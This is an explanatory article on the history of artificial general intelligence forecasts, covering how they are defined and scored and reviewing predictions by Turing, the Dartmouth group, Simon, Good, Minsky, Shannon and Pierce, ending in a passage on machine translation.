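# The history and credibility of predictions of general artificial intelligence

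## What a prediction of general AI claims and how it can be checked

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), or general AI, is a machine that can do the range of intellectual tasks people can do. The British mathematician Alan Turing published an early forecast about thinking machines in 1950, and researchers, company heads and journalists have been predicting when general AI will arrive ever since. Most of the predicted dates that have passed were too early. In the last few years, however, most forecasters have underestimated how fast AI's measured abilities would improve.

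Both errors are hard to establish because forecasters have often not said what they meant by general AI, how sure they were, or what would have counted as being wrong.

### What counts as general AI

The one-line definition leaves open which people AI is compared with, on which tasks and at what price. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard of the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It splits this into ten abilities taken from a psychological theory of human intelligence, including reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage and visual processing. Each ability is worth ten points, and only a score of 100 counts as general AI. The paper deliberately leaves out physical skills, and the score doesn't include running costs.

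Surveys of AI researchers mostly use an economic definition instead. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked 1,714 researchers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another 774 responses concerned full automation of labour (FAOL), the point when, for any occupation, someone could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than people. Both definitions exclude work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury. Both also concern whether such machines are feasible, not whether anyone has adopted them.

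A program could match a well-educated adult on all ten of the abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues list, yet have no hands and cost $500 an hour to run. It would be general AI by their definition. It would not be HLMI, because it couldn't wire a new house (one of the tasks in the researcher survey) and a human bookkeeper would charge less. It would not achieve FAOL either, because electricians and bookkeepers would still have an advantage over it. HLMI could also be reached without general AI. Its definition refers to "machines", so on a literal reading a huge collection of specialised devices could satisfy it, even if no single device could learn anything outside its own trade.

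The abbreviation HLMI has more than one meaning. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a survey from 2019, uses it for *human-level* machine intelligence, meaning machines that can collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Unlike the definition of *high-level* machine intelligence, this one has no cost condition and allows machines to fall short on almost a tenth of the tasks. A forecast of "HLMI by 2040" is therefore a much bolder claim under the high-level definition.

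Survey respondents date high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) decades apart, even though the two look like nearly the same event, since a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. In the latest round, respondents gave even odds of HLMI by 2042 and FAOL by 2098, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. Grace and colleagues could not explain a similar gap in their own results.

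Whether a claim about general AI counts as true depends on the definition used. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) tested a typical claim, that current systems are already general AI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, against five families of definition. The claim held only under the family that counts task performance. It failed under three others, and it could not be judged under the economic family without evidence that machines were replacing labour. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, on sources from 2024 and 2025, so the individual verdicts are not a reliable guide. People who agree on what to test can still disagree about how well a system must perform. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes comparing systems with a sample of people on ten mental faculties, and describes both a system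 that beats the sample median on all ten and one that reaches the 99th percentile on all ten. These systems would differ so much that a forecaster could be right about one and badly wrong about the other.

### Kinds of prediction

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) define a prediction as anything that narrows down what we expect of the future, so it doesn't need a date. They sort predictions about AI into four types.

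- Timelines and outcome predictions put a date on some achievement. Their example is Turing's, that a machine would pass the Turing test (hold a typed conversation that a judge can't tell from a person's) by 2000.
- Scenarios are conditional: if someone builds a human-level AI that is cheap to run and easy to copy, mass unemployment will follow.
- Plans are claims that a method will work if someone tries it, for instance scanning a human brain and simulating the scan on a computer.
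- Issues and metastatements are general claims about the field, such as the physicist David Deutsch's view that nobody can build an AI without a fundamentally new understanding of epistemology, the theory of knowledge.

These claims can fail in different ways. Turing's fails if his date passes without the predicted result. The unemployment scenario can't fail until someone builds the cheap, copyable AI it assumes, so decades without one don't count against it. A plan fails only when someone has tried it properly, and its supporters can always reply that the money ran out. Deutsch's claim would fail if somebody built an AI without the new understanding, although people might then argue about whether the builders had gained that understanding along the way.

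Armstrong and Sotala try to extract a checkable claim from all of these. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that AI is impossible because a machine could not recognise the truth of its own Gödel sentence, a true statement that a formal system cannot prove about itself. Armstrong and Sotala replace this with the weaker claim that self-reference will cause trouble in advanced AI and programmers will have to deal with it. The weaker claim is testable and more likely to be true, but it is not Lucas's claim. They acknowledge this danger and warn against using the method to weaken an argument one dislikes.

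Their timeline category combines two kinds of forecast that are better kept separate. A timeline forecast states when general AI will exist, while a milestone forecast concerns one specified task or test. Grace and colleagues asked about 39 such tasks, including folding laundry, coding a payment-processing site from scratch, and beating novices at half of a set of Atari games after twenty minutes of play. Milestone forecasts tend to come due sooner and are easier to judge, but drawing a conclusion about general intelligence from a correct one requires a further argument.

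Some milestones are also hard to judge. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a survey by the AI company Anthropic, found that 39% of US adults and 91% of Anthropic's staff expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. That prediction has a date, but someone still has to decide what counts as Nobel-level. Waiting for an actual prize is impractical because the committees often take decades to recognize a discovery.

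An announcement is a broad public claim that general AI is near or already here, made without the detail needed to check it. An example is "better than the average human at cognitive tasks." Aguilera Briones identifies at least three things this phrase leaves unspecified: which humans, which tasks, and under what conditions of access and effort.

A breakdown, unlike an announcement, divides the goal into subproblems and sets out which ones researchers have solved, how they solved them, and what remains. The ten-part scheme of Hendrycks and colleagues is a partial breakdown, with much more on what is missing than on how anyone might supply it. In 2025 they gave GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, full marks for mathematics and zero for storing new long-term memories, so a reader could see exactly where a claim of generality would fail. They caution against reading only the total, since a system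 could score 90% and still be unable to retain anything it learned.

### Resolution and scoring

A resolution criterion is a rule, fixed in advance, for deciding whether a forecast came true. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a study of old predictions by the grantmaking foundation Open Philanthropy, includes forecasts with and without one. One forecast from 1980 was that world population would grow from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000, which anyone can check against the population figures. Another, from 1964, was that there would be "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. It is unclear whether a chess program would count, or a program that aced IQ tests but could do nothing else. If chess is enough, the forecast came true in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, but on most other readings it failed.

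The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029, and Armstrong and Sotala accept that this forecast can be checked as worded. That seems generous, because the result could depend on who the judges are, how long they talk and how many of them the machine has to fool. Their paper describes Turing's own forecast once as a 30% pass rate and once as simply passing.

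For the 39 tasks, "feasible" meant that one of the best-resourced laboratories could implement the task within a year if it chose to. If no laboratory chooses to, nobody observes whether the task was feasible.

One way around this is to have a panel judge the outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel what share of its members would say in 2030 that a "rapid progress" scenario best matched reality. The average answer was 23%. This is a forecast of the panel's opinions, but it is easy to misread as a 23% chance of rapid progress. The institute reworded its report after criticism on this point, according to a discussion under the forum post *Introducing LEAP: The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*.

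Once there is a rule for deciding whether a predicted event happened, we can score the probabilities forecasters gave. Calibration is how closely those probabilities match how often the events happen. Of all the things a well-calibrated forecaster calls 70% likely, about 70% occur. But a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still tell us nothing, for example by giving every fair coin toss a 50% chance of heads.

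The Brier score measures how far a single forecast was from the truth, so a lower score is better. It is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

| Probability given | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |

Some publications add the squared gaps for "yes" and "no", which doubles every score. Squaring the gaps makes this a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get the best (lowest) expected score by reporting what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 10% chance. Reporting 10% gives an expected score of 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09, while reporting zero gives 0.10 and reporting 50% gives 0.25.

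A low score is good, but it's hard to judge how good without knowing how a simple method would have scored on the same questions. The essay *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* cites experts who forecast slow-moving political variables 25 years ahead and scored 0.07. If an event happens in 8% of cases, anyone who always answers 8% will also score about 0.07.

### What a missed date proves

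Many timeline forecasts are given as a median, which can mean either the date by which one forecaster thinks the event has a 50% chance of happening or the middle answer from a group of forecasters.

A single missed date is weak evidence against an individual forecaster. If a forecaster in 2000 gives 2020 as her median date for general AI, she is giving a 50% chance that 2020 will pass without it. A chronic optimist also gives dates he supposes have a 50% chance of being met, but the real chance is 10%. The sound forecaster's dates pass without general AI half the time and the optimist's 90% of the time, so one miss favours "optimist" over "sound forecaster" by only 1.8 to 1. Ten misses in a row are much stronger evidence. A sound forecaster would have such a run about once in a thousand times (0.5 to the tenth power) and the optimist about once in three, which favours "optimist" by more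 than 350 to 1.

This calculation assumes that the misses are independent. If ten people all predict general AI for around 2020 and it hasn't come, they all miss together, so their forecasts shouldn't count as ten independent misses. Multiplying the probabilities is fairer when each forecast starts where the previous one ended, such as one made in 1960 for 1980 and another made in 1980 for 2000. The count should also include forecasts for dates still in the future, because until general AI exists, every forecast whose date has passed is a miss, however good the forecaster.

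A short record can also favor the less accurate forecaster. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* describes a catastrophe with a 2% chance of happening each year. Forecasters who say 0% will have a better record than those who say 2% until the catastrophe happens, which takes 50 years on average. Even then, their Brier scores, where lower is better, differ little. Over 50 years with one catastrophe, the 2% forecaster's total is 0.98 and the 0% forecaster's is 1.00.

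### Why long-range forecasts are hard to grade

Open Philanthropy tried to assess the accuracy of past forecasts of ten years or more, but learned little, partly because the forecasts were vaguely worded. Forecasters also usually gave no probabilities, or used words like "likely" and "possibly", which different people take to mean very different numbers. Readers need the probabilities to judge a forecaster's record, because someone whose predictions came true half the time was well calibrated if they were 50% sure of each one, but badly overconfident if they were 90% sure.

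Precise forecasts can be uncheckable too. A 1967 forecast gave the US population aged 14 and over in 2000, but the researchers who tried to grade it found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which only counted people aged 15 and over. Most of the big forecasting exercises also seem to have had no plan for checking their forecasts, which probably reduced the forecasters' motivation.

Anyone comparing old AI forecasts therefore has to convert them to a common form first. Armstrong went through the collection he and Sotala used and reduced each timeline to a single year. For a range, he took the midpoint. If the author had predicted only a partial AI, or a superintelligent one, Armstrong used that date unchanged. For phrases like "within thirty years" or "during this century", he had to judge whether the author meant a range or a deadline. These choices are reasonable, but "during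 this century", written in 2000, becomes 2050 if read as a range and 2100 if read as a deadline.

The forecasts people remember are not a representative sample of those made. Open Philanthropy points out that writers who think long-range forecasting works tend to list a few prescient predictions, while those who think it hopeless list a few bad ones. Forecasters are also selective about their own records. The blogger Dan Luu, whose review of futurists the *Hurdles* essay quotes, found that the poor ones often picked out a few predictions that had come true, or sounded vaguely as if they had, and used them to sell the next batch. A failed forecast is also more likely to be quoted if it confidently said machines would match people within ten years than if it said "Perhaps 15% by 1990, but I'm unsure." The remedy is to gather forecasts systematically before looking at how they turned out, as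 the compilers of Armstrong and Sotala's database tried to do, though a literature search can find only published predictions.

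## The first forecasts, 1950 to 1970

### Turing's five-minute test

Alan Turing's 1950 forecast included a test, a pass mark and a date, and few AI forecasts of the next twenty years had all three. In the "imitation game", his original version of the Turing test, an interrogator questions a person and a machine and has to say which is which. Turing (1950) believed that in about fifty years a computer would play well enough that the average interrogator would identify it correctly at most 70% of the time after five minutes of questions. He also expected that by the end of the century people would talk of machines thinking without being contradicted, a prediction that is much harder to check.

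Turing based his forecast partly on mathematics. A digital computer is universal, meaning that with enough time, enough storage and the right program, it can mimic any other machine that moves between distinct states. So nobody would have to invent a new kind of machine to play the imitation game, but the computers of 1950 had far too little storage. Turing estimated that the game would need about a billion binary digits, or 125 megabytes, some 6,000 times the roughly 165,000 digits held by the machine then running at Manchester. When critics said that a machine could never show much variety of behaviour, he replied that they were just complaining about its lack of storage.

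Storage grew as he expected. By 2000 plenty of home computers had 125 megabytes of memory, but nobody had written a program that could use it to pass for a person. In 2014 news outlets announced that "Eugene Goostman", a program that posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed Turing's test. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot dismisses this as media hype.

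Two cognitive scientists, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, produced better evidence. In their early experiments, the judge talked to one partner at a time and said whether it was human. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) found that judges identified the best version of OpenAI's GPT-4 as human in 49.7% of games, and real people as human in only 66%. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) reported a more tightly controlled experiment, in which the rates were 54% for GPT-4 and 67% for people.

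Turing's game has three players, so the judge must choose between a person and a machine. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) ran this version with 126 students and 158 people recruited online. Each judge had five minutes to question both partners on a split screen. The experimenters told some of the models to play an introverted young person who knew a lot of internet slang. With that persona, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 convinced the judge that it was the human 73% of the time, and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B did so 56% of the time. Told only that this was a Turing test, they scored 36% and 38%. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, scored 23%. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) also reports a repeat with 205 new participants and fifteen minutes of conversation, in which GPT-5 scored 59% with a persona.

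Jones and Bergen set the pass mark at 50%. Turing's was 30%, and by that standard even the models without a persona passed, so his forecast came true about 25 years late. It is less clear that we can learn what he wanted to know from the result. Most of the judges made small talk, and they tended to pick as the human the partner who made typing mistakes or didn't know things. Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness", and that these traits aren't the kind of intelligence he thinks Turing had in mind.

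On BBC radio in 1952, Turing said it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance in a test with no questions barred. His published 1950 forecast did predict success around 2000, though by a lower standard, so Proudfoot goes too far in calling that prediction a myth. The 1952 date now looks too late, because Jones and Bergen's judges could ask open-ended questions and still chose the machine as the human more often than they chose the person. Turing may have meant a long interrogation by experts, but he doesn't seem to have said so.

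### The Dartmouth list

Five years after Turing's paper, the mathematicians John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM, and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proposed a summer of joint work on what they called artificial intelligence. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) started from the conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Its forecast was narrower, that ten people could make "a significant advance" in two months on at least one of four problems: getting machines to use language, form abstractions, solve problems then reserved for humans, and improve themselves.

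The proposal also divided the problem into seven topics: computers themselves, language, networks of artificial neurons, a theory of how large a calculation has to be, self-improvement, abstraction, and the role of randomness in creative thought. It claimed partial results on neuron networks and the size of calculations. It acknowledged that nobody had made its idea about language precise or worked out examples, and it called its theory of creativity "clearly incomplete". It also disagreed somewhat with Turing's emphasis on storage. Existing machines might be too slow and too small, it said, but the main obstacle was that people didn't know how to write programs that made full use of them.

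It's hard to say whether anyone made the "significant advance", because the Dartmouth proposal didn't define one. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early AI forecasts to their sources for Open Philanthropy, quotes McCarthy as saying in 2006 that the workshop fell short of his expectations because "AI is harder than we thought". The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that the Stanford AI project, which McCarthy founded in 1963, had the goal of building a fully intelligent machine within a decade. Moravec's recollection is weaker evidence than a forecast McCarthy had written down himself.

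In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961), Minsky divided the work more neatly into search, pattern recognition, learning, planning and induction, which here means forming general models from particular cases. A program can search through possible solutions even when nobody knows how to find the right one directly, but Minsky warned that this is usually enormously inefficient. Much of the rest of his scheme consisted of ways to reduce the search.

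The optimists could list some of the separate problems, but they had no good way of turning that list into a date. They would have needed some idea of how long each problem would take and some reason to think the list was complete. "Partial results" on neuron networks could have meant that the work was nearly done or that it had barely started. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) examines Dartmouth and four other cases and concludes that experts on AI are generally overconfident. Five famous cases can't establish how common overconfidence is, but Dartmouth is a fair example of it.

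### The programs behind the optimism

Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon, at the Carnegie Institute of Technology and the RAND Corporation, wrote the Logic Theorist, a working program that found proofs of theorems in logic. Finding a proof is harder than checking that each step follows from the rules, because it means choosing among a great many possible steps, most of which don't lead to a proof. Their next program applied similar methods more widely. This was the General Problem Solver, which the National Academies Press' *Allen Newell* credits with setting the pattern for AI research for almost a decade.

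Both programs relied on heuristics, rules of thumb that usually help but are not guaranteed to work. Newell had learned about heuristics as a student of the mathematician George Polya, whose *How to Solve It* teaches heuristic reasoning. Newell took every class Polya taught, according to *The Research of Allen Newell* (Laird and Rosenbloom, 1992). This Could Be Important's *Allen Newell* lists three of the programs' heuristics: working backwards from the goal, dividing the goal into subgoals, and means-ends analysis.

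In means-ends analysis, the program compares its current state with its goal, picks out a difference, looks for a rule that reduces it, and then compares again. For example, it might have to turn the statement "R and (if not P, then Q)" into "(Q or P) and R", using only rewriting rules that preserve meaning.

| Current statement | Difference from the target | Rule that removes it |
|---|---|---|
| R and (if not P, then Q) | R is on the wrong side | "A and B" can become "B and A" |
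| (if not P, then Q) and R | The bracket contains "if... then" where the target has "or" | "If not A, then B" can become "A or B" |
| (P or Q) and R | P and Q are in the wrong order | "A or B" can become "B or A" |
| (Q or P) and R | None | The program stops |

When the useful rule doesn't fit the current statement, the program sets a subgoal of changing the statement until it does. Similarly, someone who wants to hang a picture but has no nail in the wall first has to put one in, and to do that has to find a hammer.

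This looked like the beginning of general intelligence because the cycle of comparing and reducing differences isn't specific to logic. With other rules, it could work on algebra or a puzzle. But people had to supply the rules, choose how to represent the problem, and tell the program which differences mattered. In the picture example, that is most of the task, since the person already knows what nails are for. The National Academy of Sciences' *Allen Newell* (1997) describes Newell turning increasingly to the "limitations and inflexibilities" that kept these models from becoming a general theory of the mind.

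Chess seemed to offer another route to general intelligence. Muehlhauser quotes a history by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, who recall that the young AI researchers of the 1950s and 1960s believed a few great principles lay behind all intelligent behaviour. If so, researchers could isolate those principles in chess as easily as anywhere else and then apply them to other work. Feigenbaum and McCorduck also give the objection that many brilliant chess players are otherwise unexceptional and many brilliant people play mediocre chess. It was therefore already known that chess skill and general ability do not always go together in humans. The separation was even more complete in Deep Blue, which could play chess but could not do unrelated work such as drafting a sick-leave policy.

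Simon himself gave that example of office work in a talk, to illustrate the kind of problem he thought computers would soon be able to handle.

### Four predictions for 1967

Simon gave the talk at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957. It was joint work, and the printed version is Simon and Newell (1958), in *Heuristic Problem Solving*. Long extracts appear in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020). Simon told his audience that the world already had machines "that think, that learn, and that create". Within ten years, he predicted:

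- a digital computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing;
- a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem;
- a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value;
- most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of qualitative statements about them.

Simon distinguished two kinds of problem. Operations research could already handle well-structured problems, which people can state in numbers and solve by a known method. Most problems executives face are ill-structured, like the sick-leave policy, which is a matter of finding words and has no clear numerical goal. Simon and Newell thought heuristic programs were beginning to solve ill-structured problems too. They cited a program that had learned to tell the letter O from the letter A, another that designed small electric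 motors, a third that played "a pretty fair game of checkers", and several computers that knew "the rudiments of chess". The ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois composed music, and a judge Simon considered competent had told him it was interesting. Simon warned that successful examples were "still very few".

That evidence is thin support for a ten-year deadline. None of the programs came close to expert chess, and one person's liking for the ILLIAC's music didn't show how critics would respond. Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon* describes a contemporary who had read about the RAND chess program and laughed at the forecast because he knew too much about chess to believe it. He was right, since Deep Blue didn't beat Garry Kasparov until 1997, thirty years after the deadline and on vastly more powerful hardware.

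The other three predictions are harder to judge. Nobody said in advance which theorems would count as important, or how many critics had to approve of the music. Counting theories could in principle settle the prediction about psychology, but the answer would depend on what counted as a theory.

Simon's broadest claim was that the range of problems machines could handle would become "coextensive" with the range that human minds had tackled. Only this claim in the talk amounts to a forecast of general AI, and Simon dated it only "in a visible future". People who cite the talk as a failed ten-year forecast of general AI are applying the date from a different claim to this one.

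### "Any work that a man can do"

In 1960 Simon set a date for something close to general AI. He wrote, in an essay on whether machines would manage corporations, that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". He reprinted the essay in 1965, but the forecast failed whether the deadline is taken as 1980 or, counting from the reprint, 1985.

Simon expected people to still have jobs in 1980, although people often quote his sentence alone, as though he had expected machines to take them all. In the rest of the passage, which Muehlhauser restored, Simon said that work would be divided by comparative advantage, with machines doing the tasks at which they were relatively most productive. People would keep their advantage in some kinds of problem solving, face-to-face services, and work in rough, unpredictable surroundings, such as operating earth-moving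 equipment. They would spend less of their time doing an organisation's daily work and more of it maintaining the system that did the work.

Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon was predicting high-level machine intelligence or anything like it. He is right about the term as the surveys define it, since that requires machines to do every task more cheaply than people, and Simon didn't expect that. But comparative advantage doesn't weaken the technological claim, because people can keep their jobs even if machines could do all of them. Suppose a machine does ten times as much bookkeeping in an hour as a person, and twice as much digging. If machines are scarce, a firm does best to use them for bookkeeping and hire people to dig, although the machines are better at both.

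Simon thus made two forecasts, one economic and one technological. The economic forecast was moderate and proved right, since people were still driving earth-movers in 1980. The technological forecast was bold even in context, and it did not come true by his date. Critics who leave out the economic forecast make Simon seem a worse economist than he was.

### Good's moving date

The British mathematician and wartime codebreaker I. J. Good presented his forecasts better than anyone else in this period, because he stated ranges, costs and conditions and repeatedly revised his dates in public. His predictions also went beyond general AI. He argued that once a machine could design a better one, an "explosion" would follow, and people could hand all the problems of science over to machines. Muehlhauser collected four of his forecasts.

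| Year of forecast | What Good expected | When |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A "really useful artificial brain", if anyone built one in the next 100 years | 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1½ (1972 to 1989) |
| 1962 | Machines good enough to set off an explosive development in science | 1978 |
| 1965 | An "ultraintelligent machine", more probable than not | Within the twentieth century |
| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | About 1994, give or take 10 years |

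I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". In 1962 he thought the intelligence explosion was sixteen years away, and in 1970 he thought the ultraintelligent machine was twenty-four years away. His last forecast range ended in 2004, when no such machine existed.

Good's 1959 forecast was conditional on someone building the brain within a century, which he called only "odds on". If he meant a probability slightly above a half, and 1979 was the middle of his range, then he gave the brain only a little over a quarter chance of being built by 1979. The miss therefore counts against him less than the date alone suggests.

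In 1962 Good supposed that most of the difficulty of building an intelligent machine lay in getting as far as a small lizard, because evolution took billions of years to produce a baby and only the last million were in human form. He thought people could probably turn a machine with a lizard's latent intelligence into one with a baby's, at many times the expense. Reaching the level of the baby Newton would cost only a little more, and people could then educate the machine and ask it to design its successor. He put the cost at 10^(8.7 ± 1) dollars, or about $500 million, with a range from $50 million to $5 billion.

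The argument could be sound and still not help predict dates, because the time evolution took is a poor guide to how long engineers need. Good offered the year 1978 only "for what it is worth". His error bars on the cost showed real doubt, but he gave none for the date.

### Minsky, and what *Life* printed

In 1961 Minsky wrote, "Within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence." He was 33, and he died in 2016, before any machine had clearly done so. His statement wasn't strictly wrong, because "may" allows either outcome. His 1967 prediction was firmer. He was "convinced" that within a generation machines would have taken over all but a "few compartments of intellect" and that researchers would have "substantially solved" artificial intelligence.

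He pointed to machines that could play games and learn to play them, handle abstract mathematics, and deal with expressions in ordinary language. These were real achievements, but a program could do a little in each area without being near human ability in any. If a generation is 25 or 30 years, the forecast should have come true between 1992 and 1997. By then computers were close to beating the best human players at chess, but they still couldn't do most of what an ordinary person does with their mind. The words "few" and "substantially" are open to interpretation, but only a very generous reading would make the forecast correct.

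Minsky denied making the prediction that people most often quote against him. In a November 1970 *Life* article about Shakey, a robot at Stanford, Brad Darrach quoted him as saying that in three to eight years there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being". It would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and it would reach genius level a few months after it began educating itself. Darrach reported that other researchers thought this a little wishful and estimated fifteen years instead.

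Muehlhauser gives good reasons to distrust Darrach's article. Histories of the field report that Minsky vehemently denied the quotation as soon as he saw it in print and wrote a long rebuttal. Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, said that many of the quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. He also said that Darrach described Shakey hurrying from office to office, although nobody had demonstrated the robot for him because the laboratory was changing computers. Shakey could barely manage a straight corridor, but Darrach wrote that it could explore the moon for months without instructions from Earth. Darrach also misspelled the robot's name and called Alan Turing "Ronald".

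Minsky's beliefs in 1970 are less certain. He later said that he had shared McCarthy's view that an intelligent system would take "from four to four hundred years". Muehlhauser found no evidence of Minsky endorsing that view before 1981, and the earliest version he found from McCarthy, from 1977, gave a range of five to 500 years. By then the field had been through several disappointments, so the two men may have remembered themselves as more cautious than they had been. Muehlhauser didn't find a copy of the rebuttal either. Minsky's record should include his optimistic forecast of 1967, but not the three-to-eight-year forecast or the fifteen years that Darrach attributed to unnamed colleagues.

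### The doubters inside the field

Some people at the centre of computing expected much slower progress. In a 1960 paper on cooperation between people and computers, the psychologist and computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider cited a US Air Force study group's estimate that machines wouldn't do much thinking of military significance on their own before 1980. He wrote that this left perhaps five years to develop close working partnerships between people and computers and fifteen years to use them, but added that "the 15 may be 10 or 500." In giving so wide a range, he came close to admitting that he didn't know. His plan didn't depend on the answer, because the partnership would be worth building even if it lasted only ten years.

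Shannon had signed the Dartmouth proposal, and his friend Ed Moore, who drew a chart ranking computer scientists by how close they thought computers were to thinking, placed him slightly towards the believers' end. But at a 1961 panel discussion, Shannon explained why the argument from universality, which Turing had used, proves less than it seems to. A computer can imitate any machine that people can describe exactly, but nobody could describe the brain exactly. Even with such a description, the imitation might run far too slowly.

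He suspected that recognising patterns and translating languages would require a different type of computer, in which groups of components performed a function together and no single part had a simple job. Reviewing the main approaches in 1963, he expected remarkable advances in heuristic programming over the next ten or twenty years. He thought simulated networks of neurons were important in the long run, but didn't expect spectacular results from them within "the next decade or two". He thought it would be "a long way in the future" before machines got smarter than people and took over, if that ever happened.

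Shannon's forecasts were far less exciting than Simon's, but they held up better. He saw where the work was stuck and why. For instance, he said that machine translation results were mediocre, and that programs would need some primitive notion of meaning to do much better, which would be a formidable next step. He had a list of problems like the Dartmouth group's, which he had helped write, but he took an unsolved problem as a reason not to name a year.

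John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, was more sceptical still. At the same 1961 discussion, after Pierce had spoken about the limits of existing programs, McCarthy told him that his picture was static and partly out of date. Pierce replied that he was "not at all converted". The IBM 704 was millions of times slower than a 2015 smartphone, but Minsky then offered to bet that it could read printed letters faster than a person if properly programmed, and that it might eventually read handwriting faster too. He doubted that a 704 with more memory could be as intelligent as a man in fairly broad areas, but he thought it possible. Pierce answered, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait ..."

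Pierce had noticed that Minsky was describing what a machine could do with the right program rather than predicting when it would happen. Most of these forecasts had the same gap. Such a claim has no date attached unless someone can say when the program will exist. Pierce didn't offer a date of his own, so nobody can score him as a forecaster.

It's hard to know how many of their colleagues agreed with Shannon and Pierce. Muehlhauser found that most early AI publications contain no forecast of general AI, and he suspects that sceptics had less reason to write one. The famous quotations may therefore come from the field's optimists. He also tried to work out what he would have believed at the time. He thinks he might well have shared the optimists' view if he had studied the question for fewer than 15 hours, mostly by talking to people like Simon and Minsky. With more than 40 hours, he would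 probably have ended up closer to Shannon and Pierce, especially after 1965, when he could have read the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's attack on the field. He admits that this is a guess, and he made it knowing how the forecasts had turned out.

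## Why the early programs did not scale, and which critics saw it

The programs behind Simon's forecasts worked, but only on small problems. On larger ones they ran out of time or needed knowledge that nobody knew how to give them. The obstacles were different in chess, translation and pattern recognition, so a critic could be right about one and wrong about another.

### Too many possibilities

A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position. A program that tries every legal move must examine 35 × 35, or 1,225, lines of play to look two half-moves ahead (one move by each side). To look ten half-moves ahead, it must examine 35^10, or about 2.8 × 10^15. At a million lines a second, far faster than the machines of the 1960s, choosing a single move would take about 87 years. Looking eleven half-moves ahead would take about 3,000 years.

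This exponential growth in the number of possibilities as a problem gets larger is called the combinatorial explosion. Faster computers help little. A machine a thousand times faster would finish the ten half-moves in about a month, but given the same 87 years, it could look less than two half-moves further ahead.

Success at checkers was a poor guide to success at chess. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus explained in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) that captures in checkers are compulsory and the pieces block each other, so a program could sometimes search twenty moves deep. Arthur Samuel's checkers program beat a former Connecticut champion, but the chess program that Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice in October 1960.

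Heuristics were supposed to cut the search down. Dreyfus objected that every known chess heuristic either threw away some possibly good moves or left the exponential growth in place. That was true, but the growth can be slowed a great deal without throwing away any good moves. Suppose a program has found a move that keeps the game level. It then tries a second move and finds a reply that wins the program's queen. It can drop the second move without checking the opponent's other replies, because that reply already makes the move worse than the first. This method, alpha-beta pruning, always reaches the same result as the full search. If the program happens to try the best moves first, searching ten half-moves ahead takes about 105 million lines, or under two minutes at a million lines a second. This saving, together with much faster machines, helped Deep Blue win in 1997.

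The combinatorial explosion didn't affect every field equally. The Logic Theorist used heuristics to prove 38 of 52 theorems from a standard work on logic, while a program by the logician Hao Wang proved all 52 in under five minutes without heuristics. But success in logic didn't carry over to the rest of mathematics. Herbert Gelernter, whose program proved theorems in school geometry, wrote in 1960 that hardly any expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years. In 1965, Dreyfus reported that machines were still not proving such theorems.

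### The box in the pen

Machine translation began with mechanical dictionaries, which replaced words or groups of words one after another. The first appeared in 1954, and Dreyfus reports that five US government agencies spent about $16 million on translation research over the next ten years. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had worked in the field, thought its early progress had misled people, because the many problems researchers had quickly solved were the simplest ones, and the "few" that remained were very hard.

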